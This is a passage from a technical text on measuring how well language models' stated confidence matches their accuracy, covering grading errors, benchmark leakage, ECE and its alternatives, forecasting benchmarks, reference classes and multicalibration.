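The program that extracts confidences from a model's replies may miss one that a person would understand. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how often this happens in an audit of small open-weight models. For Mistral-7B with one wording of the prompt, their program could extract a number from fewer than 5 percent of replies on three of the five datasets. The other wordings usually produced far more readable replies, so averaging over the wordings would have hidden the failure while silently excluding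 a fifth or more of the replies. They therefore report the share of readable replies for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and leave out combinations below 80 percent when averaging calibration results. When testing a single system, a person can read the replies that the program could not.

### Leaked questions

Test questions that leak into the training data inflate the success rate, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides evidence of how serious this can be. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test with the right answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85 percent of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, and 96 percent of those in HumanEval, a programming test.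 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0 percent and 9 percent.

The researchers then recomputed each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. For a calibration test, removing leaked questions from the count makes more sense.

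Removing the leaks that testers can find is not enough. The search in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted only copies that were exact except for spacing and capitalization. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that after developers delete exact copies from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions may remain and can also lead a model to the answer.

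A test is flawed if its questions are more familiar to the model than the ones it will face in use. New questions are the better remedy. The publisher can use unpublished manuscripts, and someone testing forecasts can use events that haven't happened yet. It isn't a problem in itself if the training data includes facts such as the opening date of the Suez Canal, because a model is supposed to have learned them.

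### How the grading rule changes the result

The grading rule decides which answers count as right, so a bad rule can ruin an otherwise sound test. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their own program marked a multiple-choice answer as right only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. When they asked five models to reason step by step, the letter usually appeared in the middle of a sentence, and measured accuracy averaged 14 percent, worse than guessing among four options. They could re-grade the replies only because they had kept the full text, and two methods that looked for the model's actual choice raised accuracy to 76 and 81 percent.

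Free-text answers are harder to grade. A common method scores the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, and counts the answer as right if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the reference is "17 November 1869". The wrong answer "17 November 1859" shares two of its three words with the reference and scores 0.67 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. "It opened in 1869" is right but shares only one word, so it scores 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, this method would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

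*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven grading methods across four models, four datasets and eight confidence measures. Changing only the grading method changed which confidence measure had the best AUROC. The grading errors were related to answer length, whereas random errors would only have pulled every AUROC towards 0.5. Long answers tend to have both low token probabilities and low overlap scores, so a confidence measure can appear to detect errors when it mostly detects long answers.

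Grades from language models matched people's judgments most closely on 450 sampled answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend grading with language models where possible, but advise checking them against human grades before using them on a new task.

A lenient judge can make an overconfident system look perfectly calibrated. Suppose 180 of 200 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and half of the 20 wrong ones. The measured success rate is 190 out of 200, or 95 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this with a second set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the measured rate is $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

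$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, $p = 0.95$, $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, so $\theta$ is 0.9, as it should be.

The correction adds its own uncertainty, which the final interval has to include. This matters a lot at high success rates because there are few wrong answers for estimating $q_0$. If the judge had rejected 10 of 20 answers that people found to be wrong, the Wilson interval for $q_0$ would run from 0.3 to 0.7, and the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 83 to 93 percent even with no other source of error. When errors are this rare, it may be easier for people to grade all the answers given at 95 percent.

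Error rates measured for one system may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for two models can make the worse one look better, with an interval narrow enough to seem conclusive.

### Weaknesses of the expected calibration error

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and success rate over groups of answers. In a small test, chance alone can make the ECE large. Even a perfectly calibrated system's success rate will differ slightly from its confidence in each group, and these gaps add up rather than cancel because ECE ignores their sign. If such a system gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten groups with confidences from 5 to 95 percent, its ECE will average about 0.07 instead of zero.

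*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured this effect by drawing random subsets of a 771-question test for a DeepSeek model with about 8 billion parameters. As the subsets grew from 50 to 500 questions, the average ECE fell from 0.263 to 0.240 and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The larger subsets overlap heavily, so 0.008 understates the uncertainty of a fresh 500-question test. The upward bias is modest here because the model was badly calibrated, and it matters more for systems that are nearly calibrated. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which used 47 questions, reports an ECE of 0.044 for no reasoning and 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.049, for one amount of reasoning. It rightly says that its data can't distinguish the two.

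In a wide group, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, while a narrow group contains few answers, so chance affects its result more. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the measured error rises with the number of groups, and in a finite sample it may be higher or lower than the true error.

A tiny change in stated confidence can also change the ECE a lot if it moves answers across a boundary between groups. The system that states 90 percent on 200 answers and gets 180 right has an ECE of zero. Suppose it instead states 90.1 percent on the right answers and 89.9 percent on the wrong ones. No listener would care about the difference, but ten equal groups have a boundary at 90 percent, so the right and wrong answers now fall into separate groups. The right answers have a stated confidence of 90.1 percent and a success rate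 of 100 percent, while the wrong ones have a stated confidence of 89.9 percent and a success rate of zero. The ECE rises to 0.179.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the boundaries. For each confidence level $t$, they average the differences between outcome and confidence over all the answers, giving more weight to answers with a confidence near $t$:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

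The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so no weight falls outside the scale. In the example, answers at 89.9 and 90.1 percent get almost the same weight everywhere, so their differences nearly cancel. With a width of 0.05, the smoothed error is well under 0.01. A larger width always gives an equal or smaller error, so testers have to report the width. Błasiok and Nakkiran's software chooses the width automatically and estimates an interval by repeatedly resampling the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the width at 0.05 in their tests of language models to make the results easier to compare with ordinary ECE.

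*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) suggests adding the width of the groups to an ordinary ECE if that is the only measure available. The sum is an upper limit on how far the system is from being calibrated. With ten groups of equal width, this adds 0.1, so the limit is too loose to support a claim of 95 percent.

These problems may be less serious in practice than in theory. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared ordinary ECE with another smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. If a language model states only a few round numbers, each number can be its own group. This leaves no boundaries to choose, but chance still inflates ECE.

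Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, deal with the inflation by measuring how much recalibration would help. For the Brier score, the calibration error is the system's score minus the score it would get after the best possible adjustment to its stated confidences. For the system that says 95 percent and is right 90 percent of the time, the error is $0.0925 - 0.09 = 0.0025$, the square of its 5-point gap. In a real test the best adjustment is unknown, so Berta and colleagues fit one on part of the answers and measure the improvement on the rest. They extend this method to the ordinary, unsquared error. The estimate tends to be too low because a fitted adjustment can't beat the best one on average, while ordinary ECE tends to be too high in a small test.

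Even with these refinements, a system can get an ECE of zero by stating its overall success rate on every answer. ECE can also reflect how often a model says "yes" rather than the quality of its confidence numbers. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examines a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, whose ECE on yes-or-no questions rose by 0.154 after *quantization*, which means storing the model's parameters with fewer digits. The model could not tell right answers from wrong ones on this test. Quantization had reduced how often it said "yes" from 58 percent of the time to 19 percent, while the right answer was "yes" 62 percent of the time.

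A system that always states its overall success rate $p$ gets a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, so a system whose stated confidence is informative about individual answers should be able to score lower. But $p(1-p)$ depends on how hard the questions are. It is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.0475 when 95 percent are, so comparing two systems' Brier scores makes sense only if they answered the same questions.

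### What to report

Suppose the publisher draws 500 questions, one per chapter, and the system says "95 percent" on 200 of them and "70 percent" on another 285. It gets 180 of the first group right and 190 of the second. The publisher could report the result like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions asked | 500 |
| Refusals | 12 |
| Unreadable replies | 3 |
| Answers at 95 percent | 200 |
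| Success rate at 95 percent | 90% (180 right) |
| 95 percent Wilson interval | 85–93% |
| Brier score, all 485 answers | 0.169 |
| Brier score if every answer said 76 percent | 0.181 |

The editors can answer their question directly from the success rate and its interval, and others can use the number of answers to check the interval or combine the result with later tests. The last two rows compare the system with one that always states the overall success rate, 76 percent. The system does somewhat better, so its stated confidence is somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check. An ECE would add little, since there are only two groups and the publisher can report both success rates.

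The report should also give the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the dates of the test and the grading rule. If the confidence comes from token probabilities instead of the model's words, the report should explain how it was calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared two common methods, the raw probability of the chosen letter and that letter's share of the total probability of all the valid letters. The ECE differed between the methods by 0.149 on average, and in one case it was 0.891 by the first and 0.066 by the second.

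## Why the test result depends on the kind of question

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, states 95 percent confidence every time, and gets 950 right. Overall, its answers are perfectly calibrated. But 800 of the questions are about history and 200 are about contract law, and the system gets 792 of the history questions right (99 percent) and only 158 of the legal ones (79 percent). A lawyer who relies on the stated 95 percent would expect one wrong answer in 20, when about one in five is wrong.

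A larger test wouldn't solve this. The Wilson interval for 158 right answers out of 200 is 73 to 84 percent, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the shortfall from 95 percent. The ECE doesn't show the problem either. All 1,000 answers have the same stated confidence, so they fall into one group, and the ECE is zero because 95 percent of that group is right. If the tester groups the answers by subject instead, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.064.

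The pooled 95 percent also holds only for this mixture of questions. If half of next month's questions are about law, the success rate will fall to 89 percent, even though the system has not changed.

### Hard sets and easy sets

Real models show differences at least this large. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compares stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. The table shows the models' average results on each set.

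| Question set | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN (questions about a reading passage) | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance test) | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval (guesses at a person's lifespan) | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 69% | 52% |

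The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, by as much as 25 points on the logic puzzles. The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of questions. If each set counts equally, average confidence is 80 percent and average accuracy is 73 percent.

For HaluEval, the researchers showed each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately false, so the researchers had fixed the success rate in advance, and the 52 percent doesn't measure the models' ability. The average confidence of 69 percent shows that the models rated these answers too highly, but it is little evidence of how they rate answers they have actually produced.

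Whether a set is hard also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got at least 95 percent right, while the other seven got between 29 and 45 percent right, so no model had a success rate near 59 percent. The average stated confidence of those seven ranged from 64 to 90 percent. GPT-4o's stated confidence was only slightly lower on the logic puzzles than on the science questions, at 86 percent compared with 92 percent, but its success rate was 36 percent compared with 97 percent. o3 was underconfident on the puzzles, with a stated confidence of 82 percent and a success rate of 97 percent.

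This set is also small. The researchers kept only the 86 of the original 230 puzzles that every model had answered in a readable form, and these may be the easier ones.

### LifeEval

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary only difficulty. They give the model a person's sex and minimum age, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25, and ask it to guess the person's age at death. The model then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

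The person is imaginary, so the researchers calculate the chance that the guess succeeds from US Social Security life tables. If the model guesses age $k$ and the allowed range is $r$ years either side, that chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability that such a person reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The researchers can then compare each stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

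For the 1-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2 percent and the true chance was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, their average stated confidence was 80.5 percent and the true chance was 92.0 percent. From the narrowest range to the widest, the true chance rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46, a little more than half as much as it should have.

The five reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than the other six. The researchers measured how quickly each model's overconfidence grew as questions got harder. This slope is about 0 if confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and about 1 if it doesn't adjust. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so that model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

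Memorization may explain part of this advantage, because the life tables are public. About 71 percent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 50 percent of those from o3, showed strong signs of using specific values from the tables. But only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses did, and the model still had a slope of 0.18 and an ECE of 0.04. Some reasoning models can evidently do this task well without reciting the tables.

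### How noise can produce the same pattern

Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect* and found it in people long before anyone tested language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* gives noise as the simplest explanation. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a 95 percent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 55 percent chance. The system can't tell for certain which are which, but its impression is correct 80 percent of the time. A question that looks easy then has a chance of

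$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.87$$

and, by the same arithmetic, a question that looks hard has a chance of 0.63. The system states exactly these figures, so it is perfectly calibrated. Of the answers it gives at 87 percent, 87 percent are right.

Suppose a tester sorts the questions by their true difficulty. On the easy ones, the system's average confidence is 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 63, or about 82 percent, which is 13 points too low. On the hard ones it is about 68 percent, which is 13 points too high. These errors appear even though the system is unbiased, because the tester sorted the questions by a difficulty that the system could judge only imperfectly. If the tester uses four hard questions for every easy one, the system will look overconfident by about 8 points overall.

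So a hard-easy pattern doesn't by itself show that a model tends to exaggerate. But whatever the cause, someone who asks this system only hard questions will hear an average confidence of 68 percent and get right answers 55 percent of the time.

This sort of noise explains the LifeEval results less convincingly, because each question includes the allowed range and the model doesn't have to estimate the question's difficulty. Noise could still contribute, since the confidence scale stops at 0 and 100, and random errors near either end tend to move the stated confidence towards the middle. But it doesn't explain Claude Haiku 3's results well, because that model's confidence barely changed with difficulty.

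The language of a question can affect calibration as much as its subject does. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open-weight models on the same multiple-choice exam in 15 languages, using human translations. For LLaMA3, the ECE was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent in the other languages. Seven of the eight families had a higher average ECE outside English, with gaps from 1.6 points for Qwen3 to 18.5 points for LLaMA3. LLaMA3's ECE in Korean was 30.9 percent, so the English result would have badly misled a Korean user. These figures are for token probabilities, and stated confidence might vary differently across languages.

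### Predicting success on a task

Someone who gives a model a whole task, such as fixing a bug, may want to know the chance of success before the work starts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate this chance for 1,140 short programming tasks and then attempt them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than random guessing at telling which tasks they could do. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

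In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a program, and after each call the researchers asked for its chance of eventual success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the tasks. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail.

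A 95 percent stated before the first step therefore needs a separate count from one stated after 50 tool calls. Unlike in LifeEval, the reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success on these long tasks, and some were worse. The newest models in the experiment were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure within a conversation. They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that the model would succeed on about half. A contract is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. If a model estimates its chance at 70 percent on every contract, the expected gain by that estimate is 40 cents each, but accepting them all would earn it nothing on average.

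The models could see the results of their earlier attempts, yet their average predicted success rate stayed above 50 percent. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices and made a profit of about zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned much more, though they didn't become much better at telling which tasks they could do. A few failures in the conversation may make a model more cautious, but its stated confidence still isn't a reliable estimate of its success rate.

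The most extreme mismatch comes from a Carnegie Mellon University study that Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People and chatbots tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. On average, Gemini predicted it would get 10.03 right, got 0.93 right, and afterwards estimated it had got 14.40 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. The study also covered trivia, American football games and the Academy Awards. People and chatbots both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards.

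### Accuracy and calibration in forecasting

When a model forecasts a future event and the tester records its probability beforehand, the outcome can't have been in the training data, and nobody can have used it to adjust the model's confidence. The tester still has to decide in advance how each question will be settled, and some questions have to be dropped anyway. The forecasting platform Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

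Other people's forecasts can still leak even though the outcomes can't, so Metaculus hid the predictions of its human experts (Pros) from the competing AI systems (bots).

These tournaments are part of Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately AI predicts events in fields such as science, health and geopolitics. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

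On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score against the Pros is

$$100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is a team's probability for the event. If the bots said 80 percent and the Pros said 90, the bots score −11.8. An average of −0.26 means that the teams' leads on different questions almost balanced out. The scores on single questions varied by much more than that.

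This result compares the teams' accuracy but doesn't show whether either team is well calibrated. Suppose both say 95 percent about each of 100 events, and 80 happen. The ratio is 1 every time, so the teams tie, but both are overconfident by 15 points. Good calibration doesn't imply accuracy either. In the spring tournament, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", so a bot that always said "33 percent" would have been perfectly calibrated on them.

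The ForecastBench benchmark also ranks forecasters by accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

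ForecastBench takes its dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

Critics doubt that success on the market questions shows independent judgment, because the systems can see the market's estimate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost a copy of the market's, with a correlation of 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares each forecaster's score with that of the market price it was given. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than that price. After allowing for the fact that 527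 forecasters were tested, none had clearly beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

A system that copies a market price will be about as well calibrated as the market. That record would be little evidence of how reliable its "95 percent" is on a question with no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time. The two questions are of different kinds, even if the forecasts cover the same month.

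To test calibration, a tester collects the forecasts made at 95 percent and counts how many came true. For yes-or-no questions, a 5 percent chance that something happens is a 95 percent chance that it doesn't, so the tester can count both. Reporting the two groups separately is also useful. Most questions in the spring tournament resolved as "no", and a system may be reliable when it says that nothing will happen but overconfident when it predicts a change.

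### Forecasts with no record behind them

Suppose a model says it is 95 percent sure that a certain treaty will be in force at the end of 2040. Nobody has been able to check this model's forecasts over such a long period, and the model will probably be out of use by the time anyone can. The 95 percent still has a meaning as a betting rate, in de Finetti's sense, but nobody has measured a success rate for such forecasts.

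The best available evidence about a model's longer forecasts is its record on shorter ones about similar matters. A good record over a few weeks is some evidence about forecasts for the next few months, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2040, because more can change by then and the model may be bad at anticipating those changes. ForecastBench lists a new system on its preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission and on its main leaderboard after 50 days, so the system's first rankings can only reflect short forecasts.

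Counting too early can also mislead. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 5 percent chance of happening by the end of the year. By the end of February, two have happened and the other 98 are still open. That is unremarkable, since the forecasts imply about five events over the year. But if the tester counts only the settled forecasts, the event happened every time, and the model looks badly wrong. The tester has to wait until the deadline for all 100 has passed. Even then, many of the outcomes may depend on the same election or financial crisis, so they may count as fewer than 100 independent outcomes.

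### Which group to count over

A listener has to decide which earlier questions are comparable to the current one. "When did the Suez Canal open?" is a question about a date, about Egypt and about engineering, and it is also a short English question with a widely published answer. A system may have a different success rate for each of these kinds of question, and nothing in the question determines which rate to use. This is the *reference-class problem*, which Keynes raised when he asked how the speaker picks the class.

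A narrower group is usually more relevant, but it contains fewer answers. Suppose the lawyer's question concerns a shipping contract, and 20 of the 200 legal questions in the test were about shipping. If the system got 17 of them right, its success rate was 85 percent, with a Wilson interval from 64 to 95 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether shipping questions are easier than other legal questions. Grouping questions by ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is about a date, gives 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 answers would average fewer than one per combination. A group with only one answer can only have a success rate of 0 or 100 percent.

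Searching through many small groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time on every kind of question, and a tester looks at 100 separate groups of 20 answers. On average, seven or eight of those groups will contain three or more errors by chance, so their accuracy will be 85 percent or less. A tester who finds a bad group this way needs to confirm the result on new questions.

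A sensible rule is to choose groups of questions before seeing the results, using properties the listener will know when deciding whether to trust an answer, such as subject, language or how far ahead a forecast is. The listener can then use the narrowest group with enough outcomes to inform the decision. The stakes matter too. Höltgen's argument for relying on calibrated predictions applies within sets of cases with the same stakes, so a test that pools questions about drug doses with questions about historical dates could hide the most harmful errors.

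A tester can also combine a small group's result with a larger group's. For the shipping questions, the tester might count the overall legal success rate of 79 percent as 40 extra answers, which gives (17 + 0.79 × 40) / 60, or 81 percent. The tester chooses the number 40 by judging how different shipping questions are likely to be from other legal questions, and should use a smaller number if the difference is likely to be large.

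### Calibration in many groups at once

*Multicalibration* avoids having to pick a single group. The tester lists many groups, which may overlap, and requires calibration in all of them. For every group $g$ and every confidence $c$ that the system uses there,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{question in } g) = c$$

No system will meet this exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, take the squared gap at each confidence level in a group and average it over the group's answers:

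$$K(g) = \sum_c P(c \mid g)\,\bigl(c - P(\text{correct} \mid c, g)\bigr)^2$$

They then require $K(g) \le \alpha / \mu(g)$ for every group, where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all answers and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. In the history and law example, $K$ is 0.0016 for history and 0.0256 for law. Multiplying each by the group's share gives 0.00128 and 0.00512, so the system passes only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.00512.

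Dividing by $\mu(g)$ loosens the requirement for small groups, where there is less evidence. With $\alpha$ at 0.00512, a group containing 1 percent of the answers could have a squared error of 0.512, so the system could pass even if its confidence for that group were wrong by more than 70 percentage points.

If a system fails the test, a procedure can correct it. The procedure finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between confidence and observed success rate, weighted by the combination's share of all answers. It replaces the confidence there with the observed success rate, then looks for the next largest weighted gap. In the example, with a small enough tolerance, it would first change the confidence for law to 79 percent and then the confidence for history to 99 percent. Each step lowers the Brier score by exactly the weighted squared gap, so the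 score falls from 0.0475 to 0.0424 and then to 0.0411.

The procedure has to repeat its corrections because the groups overlap. A question about medical regulations belongs to both medicine and law, so correcting the confidence for medicine can worsen the calibration for law. The procedure still ends, because each correction lowers the Brier score by at least some minimum amount and the score can't fall below zero.

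Fedorova and colleagues applied this method to answers from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. They corrected scores that a separate predictor gave each response, not the model's stated confidence. They found that calibration by topic could still hide large errors. Among held-out answers about computer security with scores between 70 and 80 percent, the average score was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0 percent were right, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest, even though the two groups had almost the same average score.

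Judging by the percentages, the less reliable group had only 34 answers and the other had 53, and the researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem. Even so, a 40-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers then also grouped answers by features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This reduced the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four question sets, compared with grouping by topic alone.

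### Searching for groups nobody listed

Multicalibration can only check groups that someone has thought of. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a way to look for others. For each question they take the outcome minus the confidence, $r_i = y_i - c_i$, which is negative on average where the model is overconfident. A small neural network places the questions on a map, and the method estimates the error near a question $x$ by averaging over its neighbors:

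$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

The weight $K$ is larger for questions that are closer on the map. Training arranges the map so that these local averages are as far from zero as possible. This separates overconfident regions from underconfident ones, which would otherwise cancel out. But the network could also achieve this by placing every question far from all the others, and each region would then reflect only whether one answer was right. The researchers therefore penalize maps on which questions have too few neighbors, and they check the regions on held-out questions.

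The experiments covered 12 base models and four datasets, for a total of 48 combinations. In 18 of them, the smoothed calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions than it was overall. Those regions contained 41 percent of the test questions on average. Other combinations showed mostly uniform overconfidence, so there was little variation to map.

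In several model families, the larger models were more uneven. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that as models grow, their ability may improve faster in some subjects than in others. Their study used probabilities computed from base models, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot's stated confidence has similar hidden regions.

### What these methods can't cover

A system can be calibrated in every listed group and still be miscalibrated where the groups overlap. Suppose a system states 95 percent confidence on each of 400 questions, with 100 questions in each of the four combinations below.

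| | English | French | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 90 right | 100 right | 95% |
| Law | 100 right | 90 right | 95% |
| Both subjects | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The system is perfectly calibrated on history questions, law questions, questions in English and questions in French, each group taken as a whole. But 10 percent of its answers to law questions in French are wrong, twice the rate that 95 percent confidence implies. The tester can also check the four combinations of subject and language separately, but each has only half as many outcomes as a whole subject or language, and splitting them by further properties would leave even fewer in each group.

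Searching for hidden groups doesn't remove this limit, because the search also needs enough outcomes in each group. It can find only differences that show up in the information it receives about each question. If a model is less reliable on facts that changed recently, and nothing in a question's wording indicates a recent change, the search can't separate those questions from the rest.

Neither method can supply outcomes for a new kind of question. The map will place an unfamiliar question somewhere and return an estimate, even if the nearest questions have little to do with it. Corrections may also work less well on new material. Fedorova and colleagues found that their predictors did best on the question sets used to fit them.

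Even for the same kind of question, a test result can become outdated. If a legislature rewrites its contract law, the model's score on last year's 200 legal questions no longer shows how often it is right about the law in force. The model may still state 95 percent confidence in the old rules, and the tester will need new questions and a new answer key to find out.

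## Why the test result depends on the whole system

A test result can also become outdated while the questions stay the same. Suppose the publisher, whose test gave 180 right answers out of 200 at "95 percent", switches to a newer version of its model and asks it the same 500 questions. The new version gives the same answers, but it also says "95 percent" on 100 answers that the old version rated at 70 percent, and 67 of those are right. The success rate at "95 percent" drops from 90 percent to 82 percent (247 of 300), although the model is right as often as before overall.

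A calibration result therefore applies to the specific system tested, not to every system called Claude or GPT-5. The share of "95 percent" answers that are correct can change with the model version, the amount of reasoning before the answer, the wording of the prompt, the scale for stating confidence, and the tools and documents available. It can even change with who the prompt says wrote the answer.

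### Fifteen systems on the same questions

Giving different versions identical questions can show how much they differ. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 15 configurations, with GPT-5 run at three reasoning settings. Its 200 private questions cover four categories equally: spatial reasoning, multi-step calculation, the exact word at a given place in a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each configuration answered every question three times and stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The table shows eight of the 15 configurations.

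| System | Success rate | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
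| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were almost equally accurate, but Opus 4.6 had half the expected calibration error (ECE), a difference that comparing only their accuracy would have missed.

A newer model can also be much worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models, which scored 0.213 and 0.227, though it is smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

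Five of the 15 systems scored worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser that states its true chance of being right. That comparison is harsher than it looks, because a guesser's failures are easy to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the guesser but better than the 0.220 it would have scored by stating its overall success rate every time, so its stated confidence carried some information. Flash-Lite scored far worse than the 0.247 it would have scored that way.

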